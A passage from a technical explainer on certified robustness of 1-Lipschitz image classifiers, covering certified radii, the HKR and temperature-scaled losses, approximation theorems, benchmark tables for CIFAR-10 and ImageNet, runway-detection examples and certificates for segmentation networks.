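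Suppose the highest score is 0.62, the next is 0.20, and L = 1. The margin is 0.42 and the radius is 0.42/1.414, or about 0.30. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the first score by 0.21 and raises the second by 0.21, so both equal 0.41. On a LARD image, a perturbation of length 0.30 confined to the 7-by-16-pixel box of a distant runway can change each colour value there by about four steps out of 256. With the rescaling that raises L to about 13, the certified radius for the same two scores is only 0.023.

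With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and its sign gives the label. The certified radius is then |f(x)|/L, without the √2, as in the one-variable case.

Either way, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and a subtraction. The radius equals the true safe distance only if the margin falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

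A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

The proof does not use the true label, so the certificate guarantees that the prediction will not change within the radius, but not that it is correct. The radius can therefore be computed in flight, where the true label is unknown. However, a network can also mistake a motorway for a runway with a large certified radius.

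A larger radius isn't always better, either. Suppose a distant runway fills that 7-by-16-pixel box and differs from the surrounding ground by 0.1 in each colour value. A perturbation of length 0.1 × √336, or about 1.8, is enough to erase it. If a classifier labels the original image "runway" with a certified radius of 2, it must also give that label to the image with the runway erased. More generally, if two images have different true labels and lie a distance D apart, a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have certified radii for them that add up to more than D.

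Average radius is therefore a poor measure of quality unless it accounts for errors. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) propose a "mean certifiable robustness" that counts the radius as positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, because they consider an error worse when the network is confident in it.

### Why the training loss decides the radius

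Large margins have to come from training, so they depend on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Constrained layers do not produce large margins by themselves. Scaling down an ordinary network's scores leaves its certified radius unchanged, because its margins and Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor.

An image counts towards certified accuracy at ε if its true class leads by at least L√2ε, and some losses train for this condition directly. The hinge loss max(0, L√2ε − M), where M is now the lead of the true class, penalises an image only while that lead is below L√2ε. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus L√2ε, and trains with an ordinary loss. In the example above, with ε = 0.25, the artificial class scores 0.55, which is below the top score of 0.62, so the network can certify the image at that ε. With ε = 0.5 it scores 0.91, which is above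 0.62, so the network abstains. According to Brau and colleagues, a later refinement, EMMA, adjusts the required lead to the closest rival class on each image. Another, logit annealing, stops training from focusing on images whose margin is already large.

### The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

DEEL's own loss comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* defines it for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

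loss(f) = E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))]

E₊ and E₋ are averages over the images of each class, E is the average over all images, m is a target margin and λ is the weight of the last term. Researchers abbreviate the name to HKR.

The first two terms are the Kantorovich-Rubinstein part. Imagine the images of one class as a pile of earth and those of the other as a hole of the same size. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance the earth has to travel under the best possible plan. A duality theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives the same number in another form:

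W = maximum of E₊[f(x)] − E₋[f(x)] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f

Minimising the first two terms pushes the average scores of the two classes as far apart as a 1-Lipschitz function allows. The problem needs the 1-Lipschitz constraint, because without it the maximum would be infinite. The best f has a slope of exactly 1 along the transport paths, which is why the Toulouse group pairs the loss with layers that preserve gradients. Wasserstein GANs, a family of image generators, had already used the same formula to train the network that compares generated images with real ones.

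On its own, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein part can give a bad classifier. Suppose 60% of the negative class is at 0 and 40% at 2, while 40% of the positive class is at 1 and 60% at 3. The best f for this part is a straight line, which separates the average scores of the two classes by 1.4. Centred between those averages, it is f(x) = x − 1.5, which misclassifies the points at 1 and 2, so its accuracy is 60%. A zigzag through −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 is also 1-Lipschitz and classifies every point correctly, but it separates the averages by only 1. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every optimal f has an error rate arbitrarily close to one half.

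The hinge term corrects this by penalising every image whose score is on the wrong side of zero or within m of it. In the four-point example with m = 0.5, it adds 0.4λ to the straight line's loss and nothing to the zigzag's, so the zigzag has the lower loss once λ exceeds 1. The zigzag certifies a radius of 0.5 at each point, which is the true distance to the boundary. The hinge term is zero for images beyond the margin, but the Kantorovich-Rubinstein term keeps pushing their scores away from zero, which enlarges their certified radii.

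The combined loss is still the dual of a transport problem, in which each image may carry up to 1 + λ times its normal weight. This gives more influence to the closest pairs of images from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify. The developers also prove that the best solution makes no errors if the classes lie more than 2m apart. They state this for every λ, but the four-point example shows that it holds only when λ is large enough.

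For more than two classes, each class has its own score and its own one-versus-all copy of the loss. The last layer normalises the weights of each score separately, so each score is 1-Lipschitz but the vector of scores need not be. The gap between two scores can then change by up to 2‖δ‖₂, so the certified radius is half the margin. Scores of 0.62 and 0.20 give a radius of 0.21, compared with 0.30 if the whole vector were 1-Lipschitz. The two designs are not directly comparable, because separate normalisation also lets the scores spread further apart.

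The main test was to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, 128 pixels square, from the CelebA dataset. The group gave every network the same architecture except for the weight constraints and activations. They attacked 500 test images, and the table gives the percentage that each network still classified correctly. PGD is projected gradient descent, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a short perturbation that changes the label.

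| Training method | No attack | PGD, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 5 | Carlini-Wagner, ε = 2 | Carlini-Wagner, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, unconstrained | 98.0 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Constrained, hinge loss | 97.2 | 88.7 | 34.9 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| Constrained, cross-entropy | 94.5 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Constrained, HKR loss | 96.1 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 56.4 |

HKR's clean accuracy was about two points lower than adversarial training's, but it held up better against both attacks. Adversarial training did better against a simple single-step attack, scoring 83.0% to HKR's 64.0% at ε = 5. These results are all empirical. Only 38% of the test images show eyeglasses, so always answering "no" would score about 62% under any attack. At ε = 5, HKR falls below that baseline against Carlini-Wagner, at 56.4%, but at ε = 2 it is well above it.

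The older design, a constrained network with cross-entropy loss and ReLU activations, failed to converge on CelebA. The perturbations that fooled the HKR network were visibly meaningful. They added shapes around the eyes and the bridge of the nose of people without glasses, and tended to erase the glasses of people who wore them.

### Temperature

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is

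loss = −log σ(τ · y · f(x)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and τ is the temperature. Popular software sets τ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues argue that this is partly why constrained networks have a reputation for inaccuracy.

In an ordinary network τ hardly matters, because training can scale up the network's scores. Suppose there are two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1, and the model is f(x) = Wx. Any positive W classifies both points correctly, but training keeps increasing W because the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵂ), falls from 0.31 at W = 1 to 0.007 at W = 5 and never reaches zero. Béthune and colleagues prove that whenever an unconstrained network drives this loss to zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes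 through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot freely scale up its scores, because they are distances in image space, and these may be small. A score of 0.3 is a respectable certificate, but with a temperature of τ = 1 it gives a probability of only 57%, so the loss treats the image as almost undecided.

The effect of τ shows in how hard each image pulls on the network during training, which is proportional to σ(−τ · y · f(x)). Consider an image that the network gets slightly wrong (y·f = −0.1), one that it gets barely right (0.1) and one that it gets right with a wide margin (1). With τ = 20 their pulls are 0.88, 0.12 and about two billionths, so training concentrates on the errors and near-errors. With τ = 0.1 they are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. Training then widens every margin about equally, and it will accept some errors if that makes the average margin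 larger. A large τ therefore favours accuracy and a small one robustness. (Brau and colleagues use a temperature t that divides the scores, so in their notation a larger t favours robustness.)

As τ approaches zero, the cross-entropy solution behaves like the straight line in the four-point example, with the largest mean certifiable robustness but possibly poor accuracy. As τ grows, it approaches the most accurate classifier the training data allow. Multiplying the scores by τ is equivalent to allowing the network a Lipschitz constant of τ and leaving the loss unchanged, so training with τ = 20 is the same as training a 20-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss and then dividing its scores by 20.

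Béthune and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with small constrained convolutional networks of about 400,000 weights. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy without skip connections, batch normalisation or dropout. By varying the parameters of cross-entropy, the hinge loss and HKR, they could trade accuracy on clean images for accuracy under perturbation with each loss. The CelebA comparison fixed m at 1 and λ at 50, so part of HKR's lead there may reflect the particular trade-off each method's settings produced. Lébé and colleagues use temperature to adjust the same trade-off in their constrained object detector.

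The temperature τ also affects overfitting. When Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, networks with a low τ scored about the same on training and validation images but stopped improving early. Networks with a high τ needed more images to close the gap between the two scores, and an unconstrained network overfitted severely. They also prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a margin m can learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the size of the network. The result has little practical use for images, because the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For 32-pixel colour images and m = 1, even their lower bound on the VC dimension, a measure of the classifier's complexity, has more than 3,000 digits.

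### Whether constrained networks are too weak

Béthune and colleagues quote a long-standing objection, from a 2018 paper, that Lipschitz-based methods "suffer from some representational limitations". This is true when the output itself has to match a target, since no 1-Lipschitz function can follow f(x) = 3x. The objection is much weaker for classifiers, which only need to score the right class highest.

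For any boundary between two classes, however jagged, let f(x) be the distance from x to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some length cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than that length, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The radius it certifies at each point is the exact distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues use this signed distance function to prove that 1-Lipschitz functions can represent any decision boundary. They also trained constrained networks to reproduce the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped fractal curve and to fit CIFAR-100 images with randomly assigned labels, reaching 99.96% accuracy on the latter. The random-label result shows that a constrained network has the capacity to fit complicated data, and that the constraint does not prevent overfitting when the loss allows it.

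These arguments show that a suitable function exists. Whether a network of constrained layers can approximate it is a separate mathematical question, with only partial answers so far.

Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort and gave the first positive result in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). They proved that GroupSort networks with groups of two can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired, provided that the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix after the first add up to at most 1. Orthogonal matrices usually violate this condition. In a 45-degree rotation matrix, the absolute values in each row add up to about 1.41. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds for networks with ℓ2-constrained matrices, such as those built from DEEL layers. Béthune and colleagues define their constrained networks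 by Anil's condition but run their experiments with orthogonal matrices, so the theorem does not strictly cover the networks they trained. Tanielian and Biau later studied which piecewise linear functions GroupSort networks can represent in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020).

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, supplied the counterpart for residual networks in the ℓ2 norm. Their layers have the form

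x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b)

where σ is now the ReLU function and τ is a step size between 0 and 2, unrelated to temperature. With τ = 2, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2, this layer turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1) and leaves (3, −1) alone. In other words, it sorts its two inputs, so a residual ReLU layer can do exactly what GroupSort does. Any 1-Lipschitz function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1, and a chain of sorting layers can compute it. Flat pieces can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, which completes the proof.

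The first theorem lets the network be as wide and deep as necessary, but it only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz and doesn't constrain the first linear map separately. Engineers usually limit the norm of that map, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks they usually build. A second theorem uses a new design that explicitly constrains every part and has a width of only three more than the number of inputs, though the depth can still grow without limit.

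Both theorems apply only to networks with a single output. Brau and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the question is still open for several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves, so they do not come with the M/(L√2) certificate. The single-output theorems are enough for a two-class problem and, in principle, for several classes if each class has its own network and the radius is half the margin. They give no such guarantee for a single network that shares its layers among all the classes, as practical classifiers do.

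None of this establishes how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights, and in practice an accuracy gap remains. DEEL researchers trained a constrained and an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same data. The constrained network reached 96% accuracy at telling cats from dogs and 67% on ImageNet, compared with 98% and 75% for the ordinary one. With twice as many weights, the constrained network reached 70% on ImageNet. So although the constraint does not limit which boundaries a network can draw, it still lowers the accuracy of the networks that engineers can currently train, and requiring larger certified radii lowers it further.

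### Gradients as explanations

Those accuracy figures come from *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* by Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), which mainly examines whether the gradients of networks trained with the HKR loss explain their decisions. They prove that for the ideal solution, with classes far enough apart, the gradient at an image x points to the nearest image on the decision boundary, exactly |f(x)| away, and also follows the transport path towards the other class. Trained networks only approximate this ideal, so the group tested their saliency maps, which show how strongly the score reacts to each pixel. One test replaced the pixels that a map marked as important and measured how well the marks predicted the fall in the score. On ImageNet, with random noise as the replacement, the correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the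 ordinary one, but on cats and dogs it was 0.091 against 0.080. The constrained networks' maps also changed less between similar images. A third test compared the maps with ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the parts of ImageNet pictures that matter for recognising the object. The constrained networks matched people better than any of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match them. Changing an image along the gradient until it crossed the boundary produced clear changes on simpler tasks, such as turning a handwritten 0 into a 5. The results were less convincing on ImageNet, possibly because a thousand classes make it hard to define a transport path between each pair.

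## How large the certified margins are for image classification

Papers on certified classifiers usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some also use a radius of 1 for ImageNet. These radii are hard to picture, partly because the same radius, spread evenly over the image, allows a much smaller change per pixel in a large image than in a small one.

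### Radii in grey levels

A grey level is one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. If an image has n colour values and we spread a perturbation of length ε evenly over all of them, each value changes by ε/√n on the scale from 0 to 1, which is

255 × ε / √n grey levels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. A perturbation of size ε = 36/255 spread evenly over the image therefore changes each value by 36/55.4, or about 0.65 grey levels. The next table repeats the calculation for other image sizes and for a perturbation confined to a 7-by-16-pixel box, the size of a distant runway in a LARD image.

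| Image size | ε | Grey levels, spread over the whole image | Grey levels, confined to a 7 × 16 pixel box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 36/255 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 36/255 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 1 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 300 × 300 | 3 | 1.5 | 42 |
| 1024 × 1024 (LARD) | 1 | 0.14 | 14 |

The last column depends only on ε, because the box has 336 colour values regardless of image size. A perturbation can move at most ε² colour values across their full range. That is one value when ε = 1 and nine when ε = 3, which is enough to turn three pixels from black to white.

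Comparing two datasets at the same ε can mislead when their images differ in size. A perturbation of radius 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel by about as many grey levels as one of radius 1 spread evenly over an ImageNet image.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

DEEL's certified results come from *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, which tests networks built from AOC layers, some tuned for accuracy and some for robustness. AOC is also the default convolution in the Orthogonium library, but Boissin and colleagues' paper on the library focuses on features, speed and correctness and reports no certified accuracies of its own.

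BRONet and LipNeXt have the strongest recent results. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which uses orthogonal convolutions computed through the Fourier transform. LipNeXt has no convolutions and keeps its matrices orthogonal through the optimiser. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled it to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*.

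For comparison, the table includes two unconstrained networks, both modest by current standards. They are a small convolutional network that Prach and Lampert (2024) trained on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, and the ordinary ResNet-50 from Serrurier and colleagues' study of explanations. "Generated images" are synthetic training images made by a diffusion model, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

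| Dataset | Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unconstrained | – | No | 94 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | AOC, accurate | 2.3 million | No | 91.5 | 0.0 | 150 passes |
| CIFAR-10 | AOC, robust | 41.3 million | No | 74.0 | 64.3 | 3,000 passes |
| CIFAR-10 | AOC, robust | 46.3 million | Yes | 85.3 | 75.0 | – |
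| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | One A6000 GPU |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | Two A6000 GPUs |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | – |
| ImageNet | Unconstrained ResNet-50 | – | No | 75 | – | – |
| ImageNet | AOC, accurate | 53.1 million | No | 68.2 | 0.0 | 90 passes |
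| ImageNet | AOC, robust | 53.1 million | No | 42.1 | 26.3 | 300 passes |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 10.5 minutes per pass on eight H100 GPUs |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 8.9 minutes per pass on eight H100 GPUs |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 minutes per pass on eight H100 GPUs |

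On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly, almost as many as the unconstrained network, and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. Its certified accuracy drops to 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Even a perturbation of size 108/255, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than two grey levels.

The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where the two-billion-weight LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, against 75% for the ResNet-50. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size for ε = 1, because they set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. It classified 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%. This ImageNet result is comparable to the 81.7% on CIFAR-10 in that both radii allow a change of about 0.65 grey levels, but ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

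The AOC networks certify fewer images than BRONet and LipNeXt on both datasets. The developers trained the robust AOC network for CIFAR-10 without generated images and without several other techniques common in this literature, such as a loss term that directly rewards margin. When they put AOC layers into another group's training recipe, with extra data, certified accuracy rose from 64.3% to 75.0%, still about three points below BRONet with generated images.

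The two "accurate" AOC networks are 1-Lipschitz like the others, and each of their predictions has a valid certificate. Their certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 0.0% because none of their correct predictions has a certified radius that large.

### Losses and layers

The accurate and robust AOC networks have similar architectures and differ mainly in their loss settings. On ImageNet they are also the same size, so the loss settings account for most of the difference in their results. The accurate network reaches 68.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, while the robust network reaches 42.1% and 26.3%.

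Prach and Lampert isolated the effect more cleanly by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of a single loss parameter, t. No value did well on both clean and certified accuracy. The loss divides the network's scores by their standard deviation plus t. With t = 0, spreading the scores further apart does not reduce the loss, because the division cancels the change. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and certified no images. With t = 0.1, larger gaps between the scores do reduce the loss, and the network reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

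Better losses have improved this trade-off a little. The logit annealing loss that Lai and colleagues introduced is

−T(1 − p)^β log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class after the loss subtracts a fixed offset from that class's score, and T is a temperature. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the weight of images that already have a comfortable margin. If β = 2, for example, it is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and can't enlarge every margin indefinitely, so training should spend that capacity where it still makes a difference.

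The BRONet paper tested its changes on ImageNet by adding them one at a time to LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 started at 35.3%. The new loss raised it to 36.6%, norm-preserving pooling then raised it to 37.1%, and BRONet's orthogonal layers raised it to 37.6%. At 108/255, the loss alone raised certified accuracy by 1.8 points from 16.9%.

The choice of layer has a similarly small effect. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of constrained convolution, including Cayley, SOC and SLL, into the same CIFAR-10 recipe with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because some layers needed so much memory that their networks had to be shallower. Still, the two-point range is much smaller than the 7.7 points that generated images added to BRONet.

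### More training images

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to test the effect of data. They doubled the number of passes each time they halved the number of images, to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at radius 36/255, a gain that was fairly steady over the range they tried. Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and each further doubling of training time brought a smaller gain.

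In another experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network certified nearly all its training images even at ε = 1, but did far worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that lack of capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

They also suggest why robust classification needs so many images. In their example, each data point has 22 coordinates that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. A 23rd coordinate has the same sign as the label but a tiny value. An ordinary classifier can use the 23rd coordinate alone and always be right. A robust classifier cannot rely on it, since a tiny perturbation can set it to zero, so it has to learn the rule, which has 2²² (about 4.2 million) separate cases. A training set of 50,000 points covers at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier must guess the rest.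 Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

CIFAR-10 is a similar but less extreme case. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together carry about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on only those components still reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached 9% certified accuracy, roughly what guessing would give. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that a robust network has to ignore.

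Researchers generate extra CIFAR-10 images because nobody can collect many more genuine ones. Adding four million generated images to the original 50,000 gave BRONet about 81 times as much data, or a little more than six doublings, and raised its certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%. That is about 1.2 points per doubling, well below the five that Prach and Lampert measured with genuine images. They also saw diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging the network, and suggest that the images' lower quality may be part of the reason. Generated images also bring in information from outside CIFAR-10. According to Prach and Lampert, the group that had the best 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 result at the time filtered its generated images with a model trained on 940 million images.

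### Larger networks

LipNeXt gives the best evidence that larger networks perform better when there is enough training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network learns large margins on its training images that do not carry over to new ones. With generated images, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million weights improved certified accuracy at all three radii.

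One study varied the width and depth of networks on a 400-class subset of ImageNet and certified them at ε = 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This took about 16 times as many weights, so each doubling of the weights added about 1.8 points on average. Adding layers to a network with 2,048 channels helped up to about 64 layers, and 128 did no better.

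Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra size and were slow to train. LipNeXt trains faster, partly because it runs stably in 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet occasionally overflowed at that precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need a number format that takes more computation. As a result, a pass through ImageNet takes less time with the one-billion-weight LipNeXt than with an 86-million-weight BRONet.

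However, the gain over the best earlier result depends on the comparison. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 points at 36/255 on ImageNet over BRONet trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind the two-billion-weight LipNeXt and has about one twenty-third as many weights. Two billion weights occupy 4 gigabytes even in 16-bit form, so the smaller network with more training images would be the more practical choice for a computer on an aircraft.

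### High-resolution cameras

On a LARD image, a certificate at ε = 1 covers a uniform change of only 0.14 grey levels. When the camera stores the picture, it rounds each colour value to the nearest of 256 levels, which produces an error of length about 2 if the rounding errors are evenly distributed. A certified radius of 1 therefore doesn't cover this error, although such random errors rarely point in a harmful direction.

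Larger images allow larger certified radii in some cases. Suppose we enlarge a 32-pixel image to 1024 pixels by replacing each pixel with a 32-by-32 block of copies. This multiplies the distance between any two images by 32. If f is a 1-Lipschitz network for the small images, a new network can average each block, apply f and multiply the scores by 32. The new network is still 1-Lipschitz, because averaging a block of 1,024 values shrinks distances by a factor of at least 32. Its margins are 32 times as large, so a certified radius of 36/255 becomes about 4.5, which is still 0.65 grey levels per colour value. So ε = 1 is an undemanding target at 1024 pixels when the object fills the frame.

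This does not help with a distant runway, because it covers so few pixels. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 1.8 was enough to erase the runway. A classifier that correctly labels the images with and without the runway therefore cannot certify both against brightening the whole image by one grey level, which is a perturbation of length 7. More training data or computation cannot change this. A closer runway that covers 10,000 pixels with the same contrast of 0.1 is about 17 away from its erased version, so both images could have a certified radius of 7.

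Narrowing the camera's field of view or cropping the image helps with the distant runway. In a 100-pixel-square crop around the runway, brightening every pixel by one grey level is a change of length 0.68, while erasing the runway still takes a change of length 1.8. A classifier that works on the crop could therefore, in principle, certify the images with and without the runway against a change of one grey level. But the system can only crop the image once the object detector has found the runway. Doubling the camera's resolution doesn't help, because it doubles both lengths.

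The dependence on data is another problem for runway images. CIFAR-10 researchers can generate millions of extra images, and the nearest equivalent for landing is rendered images of approaches, such as those in LARD 2.0. A detector trained on one simulator can do poorly on images from another, so certified accuracy on rendered runways could overstate the same network's accuracy on real camera images.

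## Certificates for pixel maps, prediction sets and pose

A classifier's top label cannot change while the input stays within the certified radius. Other systems output a class for every pixel, a list of possible labels or the position of a camera. The Lipschitz bound still helps with these, because it limits how far a change in the input can move the whole output vector.

Let h be a measure of how good an output is, such as the share of pixels with the right class. We want the worst value of h that any perturbation up to size ε can cause. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, every output the attacker can reach lies within Lε of the original output f(x). So we can replace the perturbations δ of the image with all changes v of the output:

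min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of h(f(x + δ)) ≥ min over ‖v‖₂ ≤ Lε of h(f(x) + v)

Computing the left-hand side requires a search for the image on which the network does worst. The right-hand side needs only one run of the network and some arithmetic on its output. The classifier's radius M/(L√2) is the simplest case, where h is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

The result is pessimistic because the right-hand side includes outputs that no image produces. A network that gives each pixel of a 1024 × 1024 image a score for 19 classes has about 20 million output values, but the image has only 3.1 million input values, so the reachable outputs are only a small part of the ball of radius Lε. The right-hand side also includes independent changes to the scores of two neighbouring pixels, although both scores depend on nearly the same patch of the image. The approach is practical only when the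 worst v is easy to find, and finding it is much harder when the output is an object detector's filtered list of boxes.

### A segmentation network with a known constant

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it could outline a runway instead of drawing a box around it. Massena and colleagues applied the calculation to a version of DeepLabV3 built from Orthogonium and deel-lip layers. DeepLabV3 is a convolutional segmentation network that processes its feature map at several dilations to pick up fine and coarse detail. Concatenating the outputs of N branches can raise the Lipschitz constant to √N, since the squared lengths add, so they divide the result by √N. When they add the branches, they divide by N.

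On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes seen from a car, the constrained network tuned for accuracy classified 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without constraints. Its mean IoU, which weights all classes equally regardless of how many pixels they cover, was much lower, at 51.8% compared with 64.6%. This network was too fragile to certify at any useful ε. The certified results come from networks trained with cross-entropy at a temperature chosen for robustness, so their accuracy on clean images is probably even lower.

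### One budget shared by all pixels

Each correctly classified pixel has its own certified radius r, which the usual formula gives from the margin between its two highest scores. A misclassified pixel has a radius of 0. To flip a pixel, an attacker must change that pixel's scores by a length of at least L·r. Different pixels have different scores, so the squared lengths add up, and the total cannot exceed (Lε)². After dividing by L², the pixels that an attacker flips together must satisfy

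Σ r² ≤ ε²

To find the largest number of pixels that can be wrong at once, we sort them by radius and add up the squares, smallest first, until the sum passes ε². Suppose an image has five pixels with radii 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and ε is 0.25, so ε² is 0.0625. The first three squares add up to 0.05 and the first four to 0.09, so at most three pixels can be wrong and pixel accuracy stays at 40% or more. Checking each pixel separately would not certify any of them, because no radius reaches 0.25.

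The shared budget matters even more on a large image. If every pixel of a 1024 × 1024 image had a radius of 0.001, a perturbation of length 0.1 could flip at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 pixels, about 1% of the image.

The same sorted list also gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed for a given number of pixels to be misclassified. In the example, getting four pixels wrong takes a perturbation of length at least √0.09 = 0.3. To find the budget that pushes accuracy below a share γ, the formula in the December 2025 version of the paper mistakenly counts γ of the pixels as wrong instead of 1 − γ. This overstates the safe budget for any γ above one half.

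Massena and colleagues extend the method to three other measures:

- The false negative rate is the share of an object's pixels that the network misses. Its certificate uses only the pixels that belong to the object.
- Stability compares the output under attack with the network's own original output, so it needs no true labels and a system could compute it in operation.
- For the IoU of one class, the attacker can either remove pixels from the object or add false ones elsewhere. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the budget between the two and keeps the worst result.

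### Results on street scenes

The main comparison is with SegCertify, a randomised smoothing method that Fischer, Baader and Vechev published in 2021. It runs a statistical test at each pixel and abstains where predictions vary too much across noisy copies of the image. Massena and colleagues counted abstentions as errors. They ran SegCertify on an unconstrained network trained with noise and chose the best noise level for each setting. The table gives the certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels guaranteed to remain correct.

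| ε | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 s |

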